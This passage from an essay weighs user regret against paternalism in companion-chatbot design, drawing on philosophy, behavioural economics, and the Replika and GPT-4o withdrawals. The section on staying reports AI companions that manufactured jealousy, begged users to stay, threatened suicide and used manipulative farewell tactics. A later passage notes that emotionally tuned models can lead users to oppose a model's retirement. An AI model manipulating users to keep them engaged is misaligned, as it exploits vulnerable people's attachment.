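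If a woman talking to a chatbot at one in the morning hopes she will act on her wish to sleep, a developer that makes it easier to stop is helping her do what she wants. If she fully wants to keep talking, stays up until two and regrets it at lunch, Frankfurt's distinction between having a desire and wanting to act on it is less help, because at each time she endorses the desire she has.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is one more desire, and that being about another desire doesn't make it more truly the person's own. The woman may want to want an early night only because her parents always went to bed at ten. Frankfurt held that a person can identify with one of her desires so decisively that no further question arises. But she may make such a commitment at lunch and no longer hold it at eleven at night.

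The order of a user's judgements can't settle which one should prevail either. A user might talk to a chatbot late one night, regret it at lunch the next day, and choose to talk to it again that night. If the later judgement always prevailed, her regret would override her first choice, but her second choice would then override her regret.

### The planner's arithmetic

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), the economists Thaler and Hersh Shefrin compared a person to an organisation with one farsighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present moment. The planner has no pleasures of its own and tries to get the best lifetime result from the doers' pleasures. It therefore counts any enjoyment a user gets from messages she sends after she has had enough, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues' model treats those messages as worth nothing to her.

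Suppose that the woman's two hours after midnight have the following values.

| | Midnight to one | One to two |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure that night | 3 | 2 |
| Tiredness the next day | −2 | −4 |
| Planner's total | 1 | −2 |

At midnight, a user expects five units of pleasure from continuing a conversation and stays until two. At lunch the next day, she feels six units of tiredness and wishes she had gone to bed at midnight. The planner, who weighs both the pleasure and the tiredness, would have had her stop at one. In this example, she is another doer at lunch, because she feels the costs of the evening but none of its pleasure. A developer that acted on her wish would end the conversation an hour too early.

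Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, argue that guilt is a passing "hot" state, like hunger or arousal. Economists often distrust choices that people make in hot states but trust the regret that follows. One of Kivetz and Keinan's experiments, described in Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake*, supports Rizzo and Whitman's argument. Participants imagined having chosen chocolate cake over fruit salad and described how they would feel about it later. They were more likely to mention guilt when they imagined looking back after a day than after ten years.

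Kivetz and Keinan accept that some indulgences, such as a long smoking habit that leads to disease, are likely to cause lasting regret. It is still unknown whether regret over a year of late nights with a chatbot would also last, or would fade as regret over eating cake tends to.

### Being glad later and being sorry later

People often decide what to do by asking how they will feel about it afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Harman (2009) examines when this works. She once had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film, and decided she should work because she would be glad of it the next day. That reasoning seems sound. But a fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way. If she has the child, she will love it and be glad she had it, but she still ought to wait.

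Harman thinks the young mother's gladness is reasonable because she loves her child. But she did not love the child when she was deciding, so the gladness could not have been a good reason then. Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. It holds that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and will be no worse informed or worse at judging by then, she should adopt that preference now.

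Later gladness is evidence of a good choice, but other facts can defeat that evidence. Harman's examples are gladness that is unreasonable, that rests on misleading evidence, that comes from love or attachment, or that comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last two apply directly to companion chatbots. A man who has talked to the same companion for a year may sincerely say he is glad he started, but his attachment could explain his answer even if he would have been better off without the companion. A developer that treats his answer as proof of benefit makes the same mistake as the fourteen-year-old.

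The argument is weaker when applied in reverse. Harman considers the principle that a person should do something if she will reasonably be glad she did it and would reasonably regret not doing it. None of her cases refutes this principle. A counterexample would require a person who did the right thing, with the best results in every way that should matter to her, and who still reasonably wished she had not done it. Harman suggests that a "reasonable aversion" might produce such a case. She considers torture as an example, finds the example unconvincing, and leaves the question open.

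People might regret a choice because of attachments they formed later. Suppose a woman spends a bad winter talking to a chatbot, joins a choir in the spring and grows close to an older singer, who dies that autumn. She now wishes she had spent those winter evenings with the choir. Her affection for him may make that wish reasonable, even if joining earlier would have made her winter worse. Her regret would then be poor evidence that she had chosen badly.

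The woman who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning and regrets it at lunch has formed no new attachment since midnight and is much the same person, so most reasons to discount her regret don't apply. Her regret is therefore some evidence that she would have been better off stopping, though weaker evidence if guilt or tiredness was affecting her judgment.

What the woman means by regret also matters. Harman uses the word for a wish, all things considered, not to have done something. People also use it when they merely recognise a downside. She may regret the lost sleep and still be willing to spend the evening the same way again. A developer that asks her to rate her regret from 1 to 7 can't tell which she means. It could instead ask whether, taking everything into account, she would rather have stopped earlier.

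### Shame and sour grapes

A person may also regret a conversation because of what other people think of it. The woman might have felt fine about her evenings until a colleague laughed at her for talking to a machine. People can also learn guilt from their culture, even if nobody ridicules them. Kivetz and Keinan attribute much of the guilt about indulgence to the way Western societies rank necessity and virtue above luxury and pleasure.

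In a footnote about a different subject, Harman explains why the source of a burden matters. She thinks that parents of a deaf baby should prefer to cure the deafness, but she denies that parents ought to change every state that burdens a child's life. Prejudice burdens racial minorities and gay people, but she denies that parents ought to change a child's race or sexual orientation if they could. She suggests that this may be because the burden comes almost wholly from other people's attitudes, and changing the child may seem to concede that those attitudes are right. Part of this reasoning applies to chatbots, although talking to one is a habit and not part of who someone is in the way that race or sexual orientation is. If a developer discounts conversations because users are ashamed of them, the people who mock those users gain some influence over how the chatbot talks.

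A developer could ask users whether they would still wish they had stopped if nobody could ever find out. The woman would still have her tiredness as a reason for regret, but she might no longer be embarrassed.

Endorsement can be equally suspect. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when a person has fitted it to the few options she has, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman whose friends have stopped inviting her out may come to say she prefers the chatbot. If the developer then raises the price beyond what she can afford, she may decide the chatbot was a waste of time, and that regret would be adaptive too.

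Treating every such preference as self-deception would be unfair. Harman notes that some people dismiss a deaf person's gladness at being deaf as sour grapes. She thinks the gladness can be perfectly reasonable without showing that deafness is as good as hearing. Similarly, a developer can accept that a user is reasonably content with her chatbot without taking this as proof that she has benefited from it.

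### When staying is hardly a choice

Feinberg's standard, that a choice must be "voluntary enough", gives developers a reason besides users' regret to ignore engagement that a chatbot obtained by manipulation. Young adults in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described AI companions that manufactured arguments, jealousies and infidelities and begged them to stay. One companion threatened suicide if the user ended the relationship. If a user keeps typing because of such a threat, her messages do not show that she wants to talk.

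A developer can likewise disregard messages that users send after the farewell tactics described in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, because the developer caused them. But those messages are only part of most people's use. This argument gives the developer a reason to remove the tactics, but no reason to discount the three hours of use before the goodbye.

Manipulation is also hard to distinguish from acceptable ways of holding attention. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and readers who stay up late to finish the book seldom feel manipulated. One difference is that thriller readers have chosen suspense, whereas the chatbot user has just said she is leaving.

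Another argument is that no design is neutral. Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria director cannot give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on how she arranges the food. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) similarly argues that if a provider can foresee people using its general-purpose chatbot as a companion and leaves the product as it is, the provider must either make the chatbot disengage when that use emerges or accept the obligations that come with allowing it.

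Because no design is neutral, a developer will influence its users whatever it does, but it doesn't follow that the developer should aim at its own idea of their welfare. It could instead aim at accurate answers or at following instructions, without trying to change how long conversations last. By the same paper's argument, a provider that accepts its obligations may also leave companion-like use alone.

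Users also ask for help with self-control, as most participants did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment with time limits. Limiting those people's use does what they asked. Their requests are much weaker support for restricting everyone else, and people who ask for a time limit haven't asked for a less interesting chatbot.

Developers can make some changes without estimating which conversations users will regret. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions show secure, "non-needy" attachment and that developers design for healthy endings. For example, a developer could train a companion to say goodnight gracefully to everyone, including people who have never regretted a conversation.

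### The inner rational agent

All these efforts to recover what a user really wants face an objection from Infante and colleagues. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory explains how such an agent would form its preferences.

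In one experiment they discuss, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. The workers picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, whatever the delivery time. It seems irrational for today's hunger to affect next week's snack, but we can't tell from this whether the worker really prefers the apple or the Mars bar. The woman's judgements at midnight and at lunch differ in much the same way.

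Sunstein and Thaler ask what people would choose if nothing limited their knowledge, reasoning or willpower. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and a *SuperReasoner*, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If his reasons don't determine which is better overall, he may feel drawn to whichever is in front, and he can take it without making an error in reasoning. His choice can then depend on the display, as Joe's does.

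A perfected version of the woman, who knew precisely what the conversation was worth and how bad tomorrow's tiredness would be, might also go to bed if the chatbot said goodnight and stay if it asked her a question. In that case she has no hidden preference for the developer to discover. The same problem undermines the cafeteria argument. Sunstein and Thaler say that the director must steer customers because they have no settled preferences, but the director can steer them towards what they would judge better only if they have preferences that do not depend on the display.

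*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. *Procedural* rationality concerns how a person reasons, while *structural* rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If the woman prefers sleep when asked at lunch, prefers talking when asked at midnight, and believes the time of asking should make no difference, her attitudes conflict. We can ask her to resolve the conflict without assuming that a perfect reasoner lives inside her. But she could resolve it in favor of either preference, so although the demand for consistency gives her a reason to choose, it doesn't give the developer a reason to choose for her.

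Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If several suppliers sell identical electricity and a customer chooses a more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can call that a mistake without a theory of her inner self. A user who stays up late because she misread the clock has made the same kind of mistake, unlike one who stays up because she is enjoying herself.

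### What a developer would need to know

Rizzo and Whitman accept for the sake of argument that people have true preferences, but ask how anyone else could learn them. They borrow the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners could never gather the scattered knowledge an economy depends on. To improve on a person's choices by her own standards, a policymaker would have to know her true preferences, how large her biases are, how they interact, what she already does to control herself, whether outside help would weaken those efforts, and how much all this varies between people.

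The size of a bias can matter a great deal. Rizzo and Whitman cite simulations of how much a retirement plan is worth to a twenty-year-old. The plan is worth 28 percent of a year's consumption if he has no bias towards the present, 71 percent if he gives everything in the future an additional discount of 15 percent, and 99 percent if that discount is 20 percent. A developer choosing how heavily to discount late conversations would have cruder estimates than these.

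In a study of gifts, the economist Joel Waldfogel found that people got 10 to 18 percent more value per dollar from things they bought for themselves than from things others bought for them. Only partners, and possibly grandparents, chose as well as the recipients did. If siblings and friends choose worse than the person herself, a policymaker presumably would too. But the purchases were mostly things like sweaters and CDs, which involve little temptation, so the study shows that people know their own tastes, not that they can stop talking to a chatbot late at night.

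Rizzo and Whitman are wary of taking people's complaints as evidence, because it is easy to say that one would like to save more money or sleep longer. They place more trust in what people give up. A worker who tends to spend his wages on drink may walk home by a route that avoids the bar, or ask his employer to pay him by bank transfer. By this standard, the woman's remark at lunch is weak evidence. If she had started leaving her phone in the kitchen overnight, or had asked her friend to ring at midnight, she would have shown that she was willing to give something up in order to stop.

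By the same reasoning, the only way to find out whether a better method of self-control would suit a user is to offer it and see if she takes it. This objection to paternalism therefore also supports putting a lock in the app where she can easily find it.

The Cato Institute's *Hayekian Behavioral Economics* presents a reply that accepts Hayek's premise. The reply relies on what people choose when they are free, or free enough, from biases and gaps in information, rather than on what planners want for them. A chatbot developer could try this by giving users each of two reply styles for a month, then asking them, on a morning when they are rested, which one they want to keep.

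Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, answer that such methods reveal something only about particular kinds of people in particular circumstances, and that the findings can't be generalised to a varied population. This is a serious problem for a legislator who has to write one rule, but less so for a developer, which can give each user the style she picked. However, she may choose differently late at night, and the developer still has to decide which choice to follow.

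The developer also makes money from one of those answers. Rizzo and Whitman quote Sunstein's concession that planners might have bad incentives and behavioural biases of their own. A developer that discounts nothing still faces the knowledge problem, because it has already shaped the conversations in which people make their choices. Leaving those choices alone respects what users know about themselves only if the product hasn't been designed to bypass that knowledge.

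### Experiments in living

Mill's case for liberty does not depend on people choosing well. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he argued that there should be "different experiments of living", because people differ in what suits them and can learn the worth of a way of life only if someone tries it. He feared that custom would stop these experiments early. Talking to a companion chatbot is new and widely disapproved of, so he would probably have wanted adults to be free to try it.

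Regret is one possible result of what Mill called "experiments of living". If thousands of people find that nightly conversations with a chatbot leave them tired and sorry, others can learn from their experience if they hear about it. Mill's argument therefore supports publishing what users say months later. It also counts against a developer that trains its chatbot to keep people talking whether or not they regret it, since a person who can't easily leave isn't usefully testing a way of life.

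Some philosophers think that people could form real friendships with AI companions. *Human-AI friendship* (Weijers and Munn, 2022) rejects the requirement that a friend must have the appropriate feelings, which traditional accounts use to rule AI out. If the paper is right, an evening with a companion may be valuable in itself, as an evening with a friend is, and a developer that treats it as wasted time has misjudged it.

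Arnet (2025) replies that a chatbot may offer support or a kind word but can't deliver the mutual caring of the truest friendships. He adds that companies selling relief from loneliness depend on people being lonely. Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is* attributes the difference to sacrifice. A friend who makes time during a hard week gives up something else she could have done, whereas an AI companion gives up nothing, so on this view its attention means nothing. The article also warns that constant availability may change what people expect of one another.

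A conversation can be valuable without any sacrifice on the other side. A novelist gives up nothing for a particular reader, yet the book may help that reader through a bad year. Even if Arnet is right about friendship, that doesn't determine how an adult should spend her evenings. She may agree that the chatbot doesn't care about her and still enjoy talking to it. A developer that discounts her use because AI friendship isn't real is relying on its own view of a good life rather than on her regret, which makes the discount a form of hard paternalism.

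### A chatbot that pushes back on request

*Position*, the 2026 paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, tries to keep the benefits of an override while leaving the choice with the user. It proposes that providers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would give a short reason tied to the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

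The paper gives the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages mean that he likes her. Each time, the chatbot comforts her by saying he is probably busy. No single answer is wrong, but over several weeks the answers may have delayed an honest look at the situation. Training based only on ratings of single replies would never penalise a model for this.

*Position* describes three kinds of training signal that could help, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering emotional support without endorsing the user's view. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations and ranks higher those that end in less regret or greater clarity, which requires following up with people over time. The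 paper also proposes that the mode watch for patterns such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance. The chatbot could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user would like a different mode.

The paper introduces the idea with a comparison that fits it badly. It likens a good assistant to therapists and mentors, whom adults choose, but also to a parent who doesn't grant every request for sweets. Infante and colleagues use almost the same example to illustrate open paternalism. A two-year-old who wants chocolate isn't mistaken about what she wants, but the parent overrules her anyway. The proposal differs from what that parent does because users opt in.

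*Position* acknowledges that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen design can still steer people, and it asks for audits of these choices. It is less clear about what the mode should aim for. It lists reduced regret as one goal, but defines well-being as longer-term functioning and life outcomes, and suggests measuring it with standard questionnaires. These goals can conflict. If the woman's evenings lower her score on life satisfaction but she never regrets them, the developer has to decide whether she signed up to be guided by her own later judgement or by the questionnaire, and should tell her which before she opts in.

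The mode also doesn't help people who don't choose it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* would help them by giving the company a fiduciary duty to every user. It describes the fiduciary as an adviser, not a moral authority, and acknowledges that too strict a duty could restrict users' freedom of action. The company might have to tell the woman that her late nights seem to be wearing her out, even if she had asked only for a story.

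### What each view permits at two in the morning

The woman is an adult who enjoys most of the conversations but says at lunch that she wishes she didn't have them. Apart from *Position*, none of the works in the table discusses a case quite like hers, so most of the entries are inferred from the works' arguments.

| View | Discounting her late conversations | Locking her out at midnight against her wishes |
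|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes, if she wants to stop while she is talking | No; he explains when her will is free, not who may control her |
| Thaler and Shefrin's planner | Yes, for the hour after one | No; midnight is too early |
| Harman | Yes, unless shame, error or a new attachment explains her regret | Not on the strength of regret alone |
| Argument from manipulation | Only for messages that follow a manipulative reply | No |
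| Infante and colleagues | Only if she asks for it | No |
| Rizzo and Whitman | Only if she has acted on her regret | No |
| Mill | Yes, if the company is open about it | No |
| *Position* | Yes, in a mode she has chosen | No |

A reminder at midnight is acceptable on all of these views, since she can ignore it. Removing replies that make it harder for her to leave is also acceptable, although there may be few to remove because nobody is pressuring her.

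They disagree about a lock that she sets for herself. Suppose that at noon she tells the app to close at midnight, and at 12:15 a.m. she wants it open again. The planner would keep it closed, at least if the planner had set the hour, because a rule that the doer can undo is useless. Frankfurt's account favours keeping it closed only if part of her still hopes that the lock will hold. Rizzo and Whitman would treat her decision at noon as real evidence of what she wants, but her attempt to undo it is also a choice. Infante and colleagues would have trouble explaining why her choice at noon should outrank her choice after midnight. *Position* would let her overrule the chatbot.

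Mill denied that a person could sell himself into slavery, because he thought freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. Losing access to a chatbot for one night is a much smaller restriction, and Mill could accept a lock that expired in the morning. A developer could also make a user wait ten minutes before the app reopens. That would give an impulse time to pass, and if she still wanted to talk after the wait, she could.

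## Removing a chatbot or feature that adults want

Removal is the most severe way to override users' choices, because they can no longer use what they chose. Replika's maker ended erotic role-play in 2023, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025 and again in 2026. Neither company gave users' regret as its reason, but both cases show how adults react when they lose a chatbot or feature they want.

### Replika in 2023

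Replika's subscribers could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their chatbots. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, without warning. Chatbots that had played along now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

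On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February. People wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and 141 and 60 afterwards. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts with words suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or about 1 in 150 posts. Negative posts did not increase in the same way during the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

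The software that sorted the posts made many mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled as sad and found that only 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the user's Replika. People who write in these forums are also unusually attached to their Replikas. In a survey of 101 of them, participants felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member.

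### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had promoted the launch for months, but according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, people who preferred the older models lost them without warning. Some complained that the change had disrupted their work, while others wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

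On Sunday, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return and said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on for their work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* reports that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move creative work and other projects. The company said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring the model would let it focus on the ones most people used.

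*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *Fortune*) estimated that 0.1 percent of users was about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. The true number may have been higher. Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and if half of them used it on a given day, 0.1 percent would be 350,000. The total presumably includes users of the free version, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could.

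The reaction in August 2025 resembled the one at Replika. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, describes a study, led by De Freitas, of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent in ChatGPT forums. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 percent in Replika forums and 15 percent in ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

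These figures count words in posts, not diagnoses, and De Freitas expects the people who write such posts to react more strongly than the average user. The size of the increase also depends on which posts researchers include and how they classify them. The daily counts in the 2024 paper imply that the share of Replika posts that were negative rose from about 25 to 38 percent, a much smaller increase than Boles reports.

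### Why the companies did it

The Italian authority was trying to protect children, so its order doesn't show that anyone thought erotic role-play was bad for adults. If the company had thought so, it would have had little reason to restore the feature for existing users seven weeks later. Adults lost the feature as a side effect of protecting other people, which is not paternalism towards them under Dworkin's definition. Boles reports that Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app, so Italian adults have lost all of Replika, not just one feature.

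OpenAI's motives are harder to separate. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and that Altman wrote about users' long-term well-being in the month of the launch. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. But in the retirement announcement, OpenAI gives no welfare reason and even promises fewer "preachy" responses and a version of ChatGPT that treats adults like adults.

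If OpenAI believed that GPT-4o was harming people who had become attached to it, the company still sold them access for another six months. It may have kept concerns about their welfare private because customers would resent being told they were too attached.

Some users accused OpenAI of paternalism for withdrawing the model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes one who compared the company to a tyrannical parent who yanks away a child's plate and insists on knowing what the child wants. This criticism fits if OpenAI withdrew the model for users' own good, but if supporting it took too much effort, users have the ordinary complaint that a company stopped selling something they liked.

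OpenAI most clearly overrode users' choices for the sake of their welfare between the two withdrawals. In September 2025, it announced that it could move some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. A subscriber could still choose GPT-4o from the menu, but she might lose it partway through the kind of conversation she most wanted it for.

Character.AI's users have faced a similar loss for commercial reasons. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* adds that several families had sued, alleging that their teenage children died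 by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. The company had already banned minors from open-ended chat. The lawsuits and the ban reflect concerns about welfare, but the bankruptcy was not an attempt to make adult users better off by removing their characters.

Those users may lose very little. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer, which had bid more than $32 million for the platform and its models and planned to keep the platform running. If the court approves the sale, adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The bankruptcy could therefore disrupt an adult with a Character.AI companion less than a product launch disrupted a GPT-4o user, although the new owner could still change how the characters behave.

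Users can grieve when a chatbot is shut down, whatever the developer's motive. After the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, the researcher Jaime Banks told Scientific American that users expressed deep grief, even though they understood that the chatbot was not a real person. A developer that removes a chatbot for users' own good therefore has to count their grief as a harm, just as it would if it closed the product to save money.

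### Endorsement or dependence

People who protested against losing GPT-4o wanted to keep it. They may have approved of their own use, found it uncomfortable to do without the model, or both. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. The paper suggests that grief explains the protest better than a rational judgment of the newer models' abilities.

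The posts suggest several motives. Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, including 6 percent that did both. Wu used a language model to classify 57,419 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or the relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its replies, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Each post could count toward up to two reasons. A relatively small group of 6,270 accounts wrote most of this material, posting about ten times each. Wu has only partly checked the model's classifications against a human's.

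A user who wrote that GPT-4o was more creative may have been right, or may have wanted a respectable reason to keep a friend. Another who wrote that it calmed her may have found good support or lost the ability to calm herself. In Wu's study, 13 percent of the posts that made a demand objected to how others portrayed users, for instance as addicted or delusional. If a developer treats such objections as further signs of addiction, users have no way to defend themselves.

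The number of protesters doesn't help either. Suppose a developer removes a chatbot that has 1,000 users, of whom 600 endorse their use and 400 wish they could stop.

| Who is more likely to protest | Protesters who endorse their use | Protesters who wish they could stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wish they could stop (25% against 10%) | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| People who endorse their use (20% against 10%) | 120 | 40 | 160 |

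The company sees 160 protests among the same 1,000 users in both cases, but most of the protesters wish they could stop using the chatbot in one case and endorse their use in the other. The company can't learn anything about these users from the protests unless it knows how likely each kind of user is to protest. It also hears little from people who are relieved that the chatbot is gone, since they have no reason to campaign.

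Grief also doesn't show that a person wants the chatbot back. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who played a prince protected by a female knight in an AI role-play. He noticed that he was spending more and more time in that world and chose to uninstall the app, then grieved, feeling empty and broken. The woman who wishes she didn't talk to a chatbot until two in the morning might likewise be heartbroken to lose it and sign a petition to save it, yet sleep better once it was gone.

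A developer would learn more by surveying the same users before announcing a removal and again some months after it. It could first ask whether they would keep the chatbot if the decision were theirs, and later whether they wanted it back and how they were managing without it. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes that persistent failure to adapt would be better evidence of dependence than a week of angry posts. Contentment would be harder to interpret, since users might have persuaded themselves not to want what they could no longer have. The studies by Lai, Wu and De Freitas don't include such a survey of GPT-4o's users.

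### The loss and the shock

If suddenness caused most of the distress, a company could avoid it by giving notice. OpenAI gave no notice in August 2025 and 15 days' notice in 2026, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the February 2026 retirement and stayed high for longer. Two weeks' notice didn't satisfy the protesters, but the number of posts doesn't show which withdrawal hurt more. By February the movement had organised and could use the notice period to campaign, whereas in August OpenAI restored the model within days.

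In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine that the company had updated their app. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, while others read that it had not changed. The researchers told some participants in each group that they could go back to the earlier version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn their original companion on a 100-point scale.

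| Companion after the update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 51 | 39 |
| Unchanged | 8 | 16 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for the cold companion by 12 points, but those participants still mourned much more than people whose companion had not changed. When the companion was the same as before, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Every update was sudden, so the experiment did not test the effect of advance notice. Participants also only imagined the event and reported how they expected to feel.

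Users can feel a loss even when a chatbot improves. In another of the experiments, participants imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands of people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. They rated their mourning at 40, compared with 14 when nothing had changed. The rating was 21 when only the companion's language skills had improved.

The posts Lai studied offer some evidence that people react differently to losing a choice than to losing a companion. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to make claims about users' rights (28 percent against 15 percent), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Among the 31 posts with the most forceful language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent made claims about rights. If the pattern holds more widely, giving people notice and a choice of models would reduce their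 anger at the company more than their grief.

### Notice, gradual withdrawal and saved chats

With enough notice, a user can finish a project, try other models or say goodbye. One person in Lai's study, who had lost a GPT-4o chatbot named Hugh, wished for that chance. Platformer argued that AI companies should give people at least several months' notice, except where a model risks catastrophic harm. OpenAI let business and education customers keep using GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after individual subscribers had lost it, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

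Advance notice also prolongs any harm a chatbot is doing. That could justify immediate removal if the chatbot were encouraging suicide. It is a weak argument when the harm is late nights that a user regrets the next day, since a few more weeks of them would make little difference.

A company can also withdraw a chatbot gradually, by closing it to new users first. Replika did something similar when it restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before February 2023, so newcomers could not become attached to a feature the company no longer wanted to offer. OpenAI instead restored GPT-4o only for paying users, which left out people who had become attached to it on the free version.

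Making a companion's replies a little cooler each month would be a worse form of gradual withdrawal. The user would experience something like the coldness in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but over a longer period, and might not know that the company was responsible. The company would be more honest if it left the chatbot's behaviour alone and let each user choose a final day within a fixed period. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 Reddit posts about losing AI companions and found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves, though this may be because those people were more ready to leave.

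The same researchers found that people who thought a loss could be reversed often tried repeatedly to repair it, while those who saw it as final tended to reflect on it and move on. In the experiment, by contrast, an option to go back reduced mourning. Participants there had a reliable way back, whereas many people on Reddit were trying to recreate a companion with no assurance that it would work. A company that restores a chatbot should therefore say how long it will stay. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days in August, which may have encouraged users to think that protest would work again in February.

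Exporting chats preserves what a chatbot wrote but not how it would reply to new messages. Some people move their companions to other services by giving a new model their old conversations and a description of the character. Others find this impossible. One user in Lai's study wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Saved conversations can also make it harder to let go of a companion. One person on Reddit kept loading archives into new chatbots, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted and unable to stop.

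A copy of the model itself would preserve more. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people who tried to build their own GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for software developers. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the version that was updated along with ChatGPT's from that service, and Wu notes that the newest fixed version still available there dates from November 2024. Some protesters wanted OpenAI to publish the model so they could run it on their own computers. They could then keep it as long as they liked, but nobody could withdraw it from a person it was harming.

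## Who decides which use counts as regretted

A user who stays up until two in the morning talking to a chatbot is the best judge of whether she regrets it, but she has much less say over whether her regret counts. The developer chooses when to ask her, how much weight to give her answer, and whether to keep the features that held her attention. In the disputes over Replika and GPT-4o, users influenced the companies only by protesting afterwards.

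Users could decide for themselves which of their chatbot use counts as regretted, or the chatbot, the company, its advisers or the state could decide for them.

| Who decides | What they know | What they gain from the answer | How she can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | How the evening felt and what she missed | Enjoyment, or an excuse for it | She can change her mind |
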